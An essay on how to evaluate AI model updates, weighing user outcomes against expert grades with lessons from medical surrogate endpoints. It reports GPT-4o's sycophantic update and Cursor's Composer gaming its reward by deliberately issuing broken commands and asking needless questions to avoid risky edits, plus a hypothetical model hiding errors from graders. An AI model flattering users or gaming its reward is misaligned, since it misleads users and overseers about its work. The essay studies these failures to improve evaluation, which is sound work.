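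Outcome measures can mislead in AI too. People may like work that is bad for them, and a model trained on their reactions will learn to give them more of it. Serious errors may be too rare to measure, results may arrive after the developer has replaced the model, and some of the people harmed may never appear in the data. Experts are better placed to deal with some of these problems than with others.

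### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's first account of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A longer second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update got through OpenAI's checks.

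The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the new version through fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests compare versions on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Staff who specialize in model behaviour also spent time talking to the new version, and some of them said it felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reaction over these testers' impressions.

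The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor check partly because OpenAI had also trained the model on thumbs ratings. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to flattery, the same tendency affects both the training and the test.

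The episode is a good reason to take experts' doubts seriously, but it's weaker evidence for expert grading than it may seem. The testers didn't identify the problem as flattery, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. They were also OpenAI's own model designers talking to the model, which is quite different from an accountant grading a finished report. The test questions, which are more like a graded benchmark, missed the problem because none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI found the problem by monitoring how people used the model after release, so evidence from use also corrected the mistake.

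OpenAI now says it will block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality even when the A/B results look good. In its first account, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction may help, but people can also keep coming back to a model that flatters them.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical version of an AI model, for eight rounds. People who used the flattering version rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. Afterward, they were also 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair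 the relationship. In the final paper, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) again found less willingness to make amends, across three experiments with 2,405 people.

People reported these intentions right after a conversation, so the results don't show whether fewer people apologized or how satisfied anyone would be a year later. But if flattery does bring people back, a developer that replaced thumbs ratings with return visits would still be rewarding flattery.

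### Training on acceptance

Cursor, the company behind the code editor that most developers used in METR's first trial, has published two accounts of training models on its users' behaviour. In the first, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe Tab, a model that suggests the next edit while a developer types. It handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 if the developer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the developer rejects it, and nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

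$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model learns to make suggestions only when it estimates that $p$ is above 25%. The reward that Cursor actually uses also takes account of things like the size of the suggestion.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. This is still an improvement, because developers were interrupted less often, but someone who saw only the acceptance rate could easily think the model had become 28% better at writing code.

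The second account concerns Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain how Cursor releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, trains on them, and can release the next version about five hours later. They report two ways in which Composer learned to game the reward:

- **Broken commands:** Composer has to issue commands to read files or run programs. Cursor originally threw out examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue a broken one on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, and thereby avoided a penalty. Cursor now counts broken commands as failures.
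- **Unnecessary questions:** Composer couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Cursor noticed while monitoring the model's behaviour and changed the reward to stabilize how often Composer edits code.

The systematic review *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance* cites evidence that surgeons became more averse to risk when their results were public. Turning away the sickest patients would improve a surgeon's survival rate even if the surgeon's skill stayed the same.

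Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the reward comes from real users, because people trying to get something done will notice. This seems partly right. A user who gets three pointless questions instead of a bug fix will be annoyed, a reaction that a scoring program doesn't have. Gaming also happens when the reward doesn't come from users. Cursor later reported unexpected reward hacking by Composer 2.5 on synthetic tasks, where tests supplied the reward.

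But users' annoyance didn't stop Composer from learning to ask the questions, and Cursor found the problem by monitoring. Some of Cursor's other measures might even have improved. In an A/B test of Composer versions, Cursor reported that 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code. An agent that avoids risky edits would probably do well on that measure too. Cursor also runs each new version through its own benchmark before release, so here a set of test tasks checks the outcome measure.

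### Why a check should stay out of training

Training favours versions of a model that get high reward, which can happen because their work is better or because the reward overestimates its quality. Suppose true quality and the reward's errors vary equally among versions, are independent and are normally distributed. If training produces a version whose reward is 10 points above average, we should expect about 5 of those points to come from better work and 5 from error.

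A second measure that had no part in training, and whose errors are unrelated to the reward's, would rise by about 5 points, which is the real gain. If its errors are just as large but have a correlation of 0.6 with the reward's errors, it would rise by

$$5 + 0.6 \times 5 = 8 \text{ points}$$

and still exaggerate the improvement. So it isn't enough to keep a measure out of the reward. It also has to go wrong in different ways. Return visits would be a poor check on a model trained on thumbs ratings if flattery raises both.

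Between expert grades and users' acceptance, the more independent check on a model is the one it didn't learn from. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which documents open-source software for training on users' acceptance, trains a coding model on accepted and rejected suggestions, then recommends releasing the new model if an A/B test shows a higher acceptance rate. Because the test uses the same measure as the training, it can show that the training worked as intended, but not whether acceptance was the right goal.

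A good check can also become less reliable if a developer uses it too often. If the developer compares 50 versions on the same held-out measure and releases the one that scores highest, that score will overstate the version's quality. Testing the released version on new tasks or with a different group of users would give a fairer estimate.

### How many cases a rare error needs

Suppose 2% of an older model's financial reports contain a serious error and a newer model cuts this to 1%. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the number of reports needed from each model is

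$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates and $\bar p$ is their average. With $p_1 = 0.02$ and $p_2 = 0.01$, $n$ comes to about 2,300. A firm that produces 40 reports a year would need more than a century to collect both groups.

| Share of reports with an error, old and new model | Reports needed from each model |
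|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |
| 0.4% and 0.2% | about 11,700 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | about 23,500 |

The third row shows the 2% and 1% example if only one serious error in five ever causes a loss that somebody notices. The errors are just as common, but the firm has to find them through their consequences, so it needs five times as many reports.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they choose between checking whether staff gave the right treatment and counting how many patients did badly. In a typical case from *Evaluating policy and service interventions* (Lilford, Chilton and colleagues, 2010), counting bad outcomes takes about four times as many patients as checking treatment, even if the bad outcome can only happen when staff make a treatment error. If the error accounts for just a quarter of the risk, counting outcomes takes more than 200 times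 as many.

They also describe a hospital computer system that costs £200 per patient and would be worth buying if it saved two lives per 1,000 admissions. If 10% of patients normally die, a study would need about 700,000 patients to detect that benefit. An improvement can therefore be worth paying for but too small for any affordable study to detect.

An accountant with access to the ledgers can find a double-counted subsidiary in a single report, work out why the model made the mistake, and judge whether it's likely to do so again. But the accountant can't tell from one report how common the mistake is. An accountant who simply read a random sample would need the same 2,300 reports from each of the two models, which would take about 4,600 hours at an hour per report. Even if 150 reports had no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be 2%.

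Experts can save most of this effort by choosing which reports to check. Suppose all the serious errors occur in the tenth of reports that cover subsidiaries trading with one another. Within that group, the two models' error rates are 20% and 10%, so 200 such reports from each model would be enough. A developer can have both models write them this week, while a field trial has to wait until firms need such reports. This only works if experts guess correctly where the errors are.

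Mant and Hicks, in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, found that checking how hospitals treated heart attacks could reveal differences between them that death rates would miss. They could rely on those checks because randomized trials had already shown that the treatments saved lives. Nobody has shown a comparable benefit for most of what experts reward in a financial report.

Sample size is less of an obstacle for a company with hundreds of millions of users, which could collect 2,300 cases in minutes. But the company would still have to find out which cases contained an error. More users wouldn't have fixed OpenAI's A/B test either, because a larger test would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the flattering model.

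### Late results and null results

By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Cursor can update Composer much more often. At its fastest pace, a bug that surfaces after 30 days could come from a version that the company has since replaced more than 140 times. The bug would surface too late to affect the decision to release that version.

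Firms can still learn from late results if they record which model produced each piece of work. They can also keep a small random share of work on the older model as a baseline for errors found a year later, although this means some people have to keep using that model. Firms may then learn about the training method. For example, if late errors increase after each round of training on expert grades, the developer has a reason to change the grading even though the models that made the errors are gone.

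An outcome can also stay the same because of poor staff training, bonuses that reward speed over accuracy, or a bottleneck such as waiting for the director's signature. Randomly assigning reports to the old or new model ensures that a change in bonuses affects both groups alike. But a bottleneck can hide the difference between a good model and a bad one even in a well-run trial.

A null result may also contain very little information. Suppose a firm checks 500 reports from its old model and 500 from its new one, and finds ten serious errors in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in error rates is about ±1.7 percentage points, so the new model could have halved the error rate or nearly doubled it. The firm should report that range, because readers may take "no difference" to mean that both possibilities were ruled out.

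Even large amounts of outcome data can be hard to interpret. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?*, a systematic review of 36 studies, found that researchers using the same approach had reached conflicting conclusions. These death rates were already adjusted for how ill the patients were, and AI developers seldom have an equally good way to adjust for the difficulty of their users' tasks.

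### Harm that never enters the data

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the person who might have received an apology took no part in the conversation and didn't rate it. The flattering model was less likely to mention that person or their point of view. So the user's satisfaction can be sincere and still not reflect the main harm, which is to that person.

The same thing can happen at work. If a bank lends money because a report counts a subsidiary's revenue twice, the loss will appear in the bank's accounts, while the firm that wrote the report may record the loan as a success. If an AI system's summary of a job application leaves out a qualification, the applicant is rejected and the employer never finds out whom it missed. Other harms appear too late for most studies to measure. One example is the risk of a stroke ten years later, which divided the two groups of physicians in Kano.

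Outside judges can catch some of this. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. Reddit voters could be wrong about who was at fault, but they had no stake in the conflict and no reason to make the poster feel better.

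A grader who has to judge whether a client would be happy with a report is likely to overlook harm to a bank that relies on its figures, just as the client would. The grading instructions therefore have to ask about harm to third parties. A firm can sometimes measure that harm directly too, for instance by asking the bank a year later whether the figures held up.

### Where each kind of evidence is stronger

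Outcome measures are strongest when errors are common, show up quickly, and are visible to the person using the work. A careful expert grader becomes more useful as those conditions fail.

| Error | Can the user see it? | How common? | When does it show? | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A support reply doesn't fix the customer's account | Yes | Common | Within minutes | Outcomes |
| A report lacks the breakdown the board wants | Yes | Common | Within days | Outcomes, since graders don't know what the board wants |
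| A code change breaks another part of the program | Yes, once it runs | Fairly common | Days or weeks | Outcomes, if reviewers didn't think to test that part |
| A chatbot flatters someone who is in the wrong | Seldom | Common | Perhaps never | Experts, if the developer asks them about flattery |
| A report counts a subsidiary's revenue twice | Seldom | Rare | After months | Accountants with the ledgers, working on risky cases |
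| A code change opens a security hole | No | Rare | After years | Security specialists, with later incidents to show what they missed |

Whether an outcome measure is the weaker check also depends on how broad the question is. *Benchmarking Strategies for Measuring the Quality of Healthcare* suggests using outcomes to judge a whole region or country and checks on the care itself to judge a single doctor. A firm that wants to know whether AI was worth buying has a broad question, because the model may have changed hundreds of small tasks, for better or worse, and nobody could grade them all. A developer that wants to know whether one round of training improved the arithmetic in financial reports has a narrow question, which an accountant can answer sooner than an outcome measure could.

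Cost can still make the outcome measure the better choice. Lilford, Chilton and colleagues describe a study on preventing infections from the tubes that hospitals insert into large veins. Watching staff to check that they followed every precaution would have been very expensive, and the researchers expected a large effect, so they counted infections instead. Similarly, a firm whose customers already report every wrong invoice should probably count those reports before it pays anyone to grade invoices.

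## Calibrating grades against outcomes

Because outcomes arrive slowly, a developer would like to use expert grades as a surrogate from week to week and check them against outcomes only occasionally. Since the 1980s, medical researchers have studied when surrogates can be trusted, because measuring blood pressure or tumour size instead of deaths makes a drug trial much shorter.

### The heart drugs

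People with a certain kind of irregular heartbeat are almost four times as likely to die of heart problems, so doctors hoped that suppressing irregular beats after a heart attack would save lives. Fleming and DeMets recount in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved three drugs that suppressed these beats. It approved them for patients with severe symptoms, before anyone had tested whether the drugs reduced deaths. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them.

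The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then randomly assigned heart attack survivors to one of three drugs or a placebo. It enrolled only people whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, so the measure was improving as intended. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final figures for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Later results showed that the third drug also raised the risk of death.

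Fleming and DeMets say we can only speculate about the reasons. A damaged heart may cause both irregular beats and early death, in which case stopping the irregular beats would not repair the damage. The drugs must also have done some harm, since patients taking them did worse than those on placebo.

The same measure can predict outcomes well for one treatment and poorly for another. In 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, levels fell by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, so total deaths rose by 1%. But in a trial of simvastatin, a newer drug, cholesterol fell by 25% and total deaths fell by 30%.

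### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measure is a surrogate only if testing whether treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. In practice, this requires that once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome. If $S$ is the grade, $Y$ the outcome and $W$ the version of the model, the criterion is

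$$P(Y \mid S, W) = P(Y \mid S)$$

The surrogate must also tell us something about the outcome, or a random number would qualify.

For financial reports, this means two reports with the same grade must be equally likely to hold up, whichever version of the model wrote them. Prentice stresses that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. In lung cancer prevention, smoking records might be a good surrogate for comparing educational programmes but would be useless for comparing drugs. Similarly, expert grades might be a good surrogate when a developer trains a model on more accounting problems, but a bad one when the developer trains it against a judge that shares the experts' tastes.

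### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that is strongly and positively correlated with the outcome and still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. VanderWeele (2013) discusses it in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, and *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses heart drugs as its example.

Some invented figures show how training could produce the paradox. Graders give each financial report a high or low grade, and an auditor later checks it for serious errors.

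| | Old model | New model, if grades keep their meaning | New model, if training has changed their meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with a high grade | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Errors among high-graded reports | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| Errors among low-graded reports | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Errors among all reports | 5% | 3.2% | 6.4% |

In the last column, grades are much higher and the reports are worse. High-graded reports still contain fewer errors than low-graded ones, so a developer who checked the grades against errors in the new model's reports would conclude that the grades work. In the old model's reports, a clear layout and believable margins were signs that the rest of the report was sound, but training taught the new model to produce those features directly.

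*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Applied to grades, they are:

1. For each version of the model, better grades go with better outcomes.
2. The new version is at least as likely as the old one to exceed any given grade.
3. At any given grade, the new version's reports turn out at least as well as the old version's.

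The last column of the table meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because the error rate among high-graded reports rose from 2% to 6%. A developer needs outcomes for both versions to check the third condition.

A developer that doesn't have those outcomes yet can at least ask three questions from VanderWeele, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarizes. The first is whether the treatment might harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. For instance, a more confident style might lead the finance director to check less. The second is whether something else, such as how careful the writer was, explains the correlation between the surrogate and the outcome. The third is whether the treatment improves the surrogate in one group while the surrogate matters in another. Training might raise grades mainly on routine internal reports, where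 errors do little damage, and hardly at all on reports that go to a bank.

Answering these questions takes judgment, and the people who answer them may have a stake in the result. Averages can also hide harm to some clients. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work by Ma and colleagues on estimating the proportion of individuals whose surrogate marker improves while their actual outcome gets worse.

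### Comparing training changes instead of documents

Cancer researchers have data on both kinds of comparison. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two questions. The first is whether a surrogate measure predicts the outcome for individual patients. The second is whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Researchers can study the first in any group of patients, but they need several randomized trials to study the second.

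In one analysis of 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients, the surrogate was whether any invasive cancer remained after pre-surgery drug treatment. Patients with none left had relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of the rest (hazard ratio 0.44). But across the trials, a treatment's effect on the surrogate explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those events (95% confidence interval 0% to 25%). The surrogate therefore helped predict how a patient would do but was nearly useless for choosing between treatments.

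Another breast cancer surrogate, how long patients lived without the disease returning, did much better. In trials of drugs for tumours with a protein called HER2, the drugs' effect on this measure explained 85% of the variation in their effect on survival. A surrogate can therefore pass both tests, but passing the first doesn't show that it will pass the second.

In AI training, a patient corresponds to one report, and a trial corresponds to one update from an old version to a new one. A finding that high-graded reports contain fewer errors, even in a sample of 100,000, applies only to individual reports. To find out whether grades can guide training, a developer has to know whether the updates that raised grades most also improved outcomes most.

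Buyse and colleagues give another reason why a surrogate may not predict survival. Doctors who see a poor result on the surrogate may treat the patient more aggressively, which can erase the difference in survival between the original treatments. Similarly, if a firm showed the grades to its staff and they rewrote the low-graded reports, this could erase the difference in outcomes between low-graded and high-graded work. To learn what the grades predict, the firm should withhold them from the people who use the work.

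A validated surrogate can also stop working. In ten early trials in advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on the time before the disease got worse explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it explained 46%. Buyse and colleagues link the drop to the wider choice of treatments for patients after their disease got worse. A developer that has validated its grades should therefore test them again whenever it changes how it trains its models, especially if the new reward resembles the grade.

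### Combining several early measures

A developer can also combine the grade with other measures that arrive early. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, do this by using older data to predict the long-term outcome from several short-term ones. If $S$ now stands for all the short-term measures and $X$ for what was known beforehand, such as the type of report, the index is

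$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s, X=x]$$

The estimated effect of a new treatment is the difference in the average index between people who received it and people who didn't. Suppose that in last year's records, each extra grade point goes with $40 less in later losses per report, and each extra hour of repair goes with $30 more. If a new model raises the average grade by half a point and cuts repairs by 0.4 hours, the predicted saving is $0.5 \times 40 + 0.4 \times 30 = \$32$ per report.

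This prediction is right only under three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: nothing else explains the difference between the two groups, which random assignment ensures.
- Surrogacy: the treatment affects the outcome only through the short-term measures. This is Prentice's criterion, applied to all of them together.
- Comparability: the short-term measures predict the outcome in the new data as they did in the old data.

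Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results for one location, Riverside, and learned the index from three others. Their estimate from six quarters of data came close to the programme's effect on employment over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of an estimate based on the long-term results.

Their clickbait example is closer to AI training. If people who click on informative adverts often buy the product, clicks look like a good surrogate for sales. An advertiser who then switches to clickbait will get more clicks without more sales. Adding time spent on the website makes the index harder to inflate this way, but extra measures help less if the new treatment can inflate them all at once. A model that hides its errors better might get higher grades and need fewer repairs because the errors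 go unnoticed, so the deception would raise the index through both measures.

Surrogacy and comparability are also impossible to check when the older data don't record the treatment and the newer data don't yet contain the outcome. Athey and colleagues could check them because they had treatment and outcome data for all four locations. They suggest building a "library" of indices that have matched long-term effects in several studies. AI developers could build one too, but someone would first have to follow several model updates long enough to measure their outcomes.

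### What AI researchers have tested so far

A limited search found no published study in which an AI laboratory trained successive versions of a model on rewards assigned by a judge and tested whether gains in expert grades predicted gains in real outcomes. Laboratories may have done this privately. Brand and Burnham expect benchmark gains to go along with real usefulness, but they don't test this. OpenAI's comparison of GDPval gains with usage across departments covers only one model upgrade.

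The nearest method is in work by Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They treat a cheap AI judge's score as a surrogate for a more expensive one. First, they get expensive scores for a small share of one system's answers and fit a curve $f$ that predicts the expensive score from the cheap one and the length of the answer. Then, for each new system, they get a few more expensive scores and test whether the curve's errors still average zero:

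$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[Y - f(S,X)] = 0$$

If a calibration curve's estimates don't match a system's outcomes, the developer has to refit the curve or stop using it to estimate that system's quality. Landesberg and Narayan point out that the curve can fail even when users' requests stay the same, because a new system may answer in a style that the judge overrates.

The test covered five systems and 4,961 prompts. The curve still held for a near-copy of the original system, a "premium" version and a version with different instructions, but it overestimated the quality of a deliberately unhelpful system by 0.31 on average. Across the settings tested, the method put an average of 94% of pairs of systems in the right order. With the judge's raw scores instead, the 95% confidence intervals missed the true value in all 50 repetitions.

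The expensive score came from GPT-5, however, so the study shows that one model's scores can predict another's, not what happens to a client. None of the five systems seems to have been trained against the judge, and a system that has learned to look helpful is probably much harder to catch than a deliberately unhelpful one. Errors that average zero can still be large for particular kinds of work, so Landesberg and Narayan suggest also checking them separately in ten bands.

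Still, the same audit would work with an expert grade as $S$ and a real outcome as $Y$, because the method doesn't require the expensive measure to be a model's score.

### A procedure for model updates

A developer whose model writes financial reports could calibrate its grades like this:

1. Choose the outcome before training starts, including how long to wait for it.
2. Keep the outcome out of the reward, and don't use it to choose among candidate versions.
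3. When a new version is ready, randomly assign each incoming request to the old or the new version, with the same tools and instructions. Don't tell clients or graders which version wrote a report.
4. For every report, record the grade, whether the client accepted it, how long repairs took, and any errors found later.
5. Have accountants with access to the ledgers audit a random sample of the accepted reports from each version, since clients miss some errors.
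6. After each update, calculate the change in the average grade, $\Delta G$, and in the outcome, $\Delta Y$. Then fit a line across updates:

$$\Delta Y_k = a + b\,\Delta G_k + e_k$$

7. Decide in advance what result would demote the grade, meaning that the developer would no longer release a version on the strength of its grades.

In the equation, $k$ indexes the updates and $e_k$ is the error. The slope $b$ is the gain in outcome for each extra point of grade. If the grade captures everything that matters, the intercept $a$ should be near zero, because an update that leaves grades unchanged shouldn't affect outcomes.

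The developer doesn't have to delay every release until the outcomes arrive. The FDA sometimes grants a drug accelerated approval based on a surrogate, but still requires evidence of long-term benefit for full approval. A developer could similarly release a new version based on its grades, keep using the old version for a share of requests, and withdraw the new one if its outcomes are worse.

### An invented example with five updates

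Suppose a company follows this procedure for five updates. The outcome it measures is the share of reports that clients accept and don't return for correction within 90 days. That share starts at 65%. For each update, the company assigns 2,000 reports to the old version and 2,000 to the new one. Grades are on a 100-point scale, and all figures here are invented.

| Update | Change in average grade | Change in share of reports that hold up | 95% confidence interval |
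|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | +3.0 points | 0.1 to 5.9 |
| 2 | +6 | +5.5 points | 2.7 to 8.3 |
| 3 | +5 | +3.5 points | 0.8 to 6.2 |
| 4 | +7 | +0.5 points | −2.1 to 3.1 |
| 5 | +8 | −4.0 points | −6.7 to −1.3 |

Three updates are too few to show whether gains in grades predict gains in outcomes. The update with the largest gain in grades also had the largest gain in outcomes, and the correlation is 0.94, but the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from −4.3 to 6.8, so the slope could be positive or negative. The company does have good evidence that each update improved its reports, but that evidence comes from the randomized comparisons and doesn't depend on the grades.

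Over the first three updates, the grade rose 15 points and the outcome rose 12, or 0.8 outcome points per grade point. Suppose the company decided at this stage to demote the grade if the whole confidence interval for a later update's outcome gain fell below half the gain this ratio predicts. For update 4, the ratio predicts a gain of 5.6 points, half of which is 2.8. The interval's upper end is 3.1, just above that threshold, so the company does not demote the grade. For update 5, the ratio predicts a gain of 6.4 points, but the interval lies entirely below zero, so the company demotes the grade.

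A stricter rule would have caught the problem one update earlier, but it would also demote good grades more often. The company has to choose between these risks before it sees the results. Otherwise, it will be tempted to explain away update 4, particularly if the new version has already impressed its customers' managers.

One randomized comparison is enough to show that the grade failed for update 5, but not why it failed. Stricter clients can't explain the failure, because they would have been equally strict with the old version's reports. But training may have taught the model to please graders, or the new version may have followed the graders' preferred layout when clients wanted their own. The line fitted to all five updates slopes downwards, with a confidence interval for the slope from −4.6 to 1.2, but we can't tell from it whether the grade stopped working after update 3 or fails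 whenever its gains are large.

The company could easily miss the problem if it compared the levels of the two measures instead of their changes. Over the five updates, the average grade rose by 30 points and the share of reports that held up rose from 65% to 73.5%. Grades and outcomes have a correlation of +0.74 across the six versions, but their changes have a correlation of −0.74 across the five updates. The correlation across versions is positive mainly because the early versions were worse on both measures.

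The individual reports can help explain the failure. Suppose that in the last comparison, 800 reports from the old version and 1,200 from the new one scored above 80, and that 85% of those old reports held up but only 76% of the new ones did. The nine-point gap has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so it's unlikely to be chance. A high grade is now weaker evidence that a report will hold up, which violates Prentice's criterion.

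This check tends to favour a version that really is better. Grades are noisy, so when reports from a better and a worse version get the same grade, the better version's report is more likely to have been graded too low. We would therefore expect the better version's reports to turn out slightly better at any given grade. If they turn out worse, the company should take that seriously.

The company would need more updates to validate the grade rather than just catch one failure. With five updates, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.7, the company would need about 14 updates for an 80% chance of detecting it, and it would probably have changed its training method by then.

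The company could calibrate grades against outcomes faster by deliberately varying how it trains its models. From one starting model, it could train a dozen versions for different lengths of time and against different judges, then randomly assign incoming requests among them. This would show how far training can raise the grade before outcomes stop improving, much as Gao and colleagues did using a large reward model as the gold measure. Some clients would receive worse reports than usual, so the company would have to audit these reports more heavily before anyone relied on them. The results would also apply only to training methods like the ones it tried.
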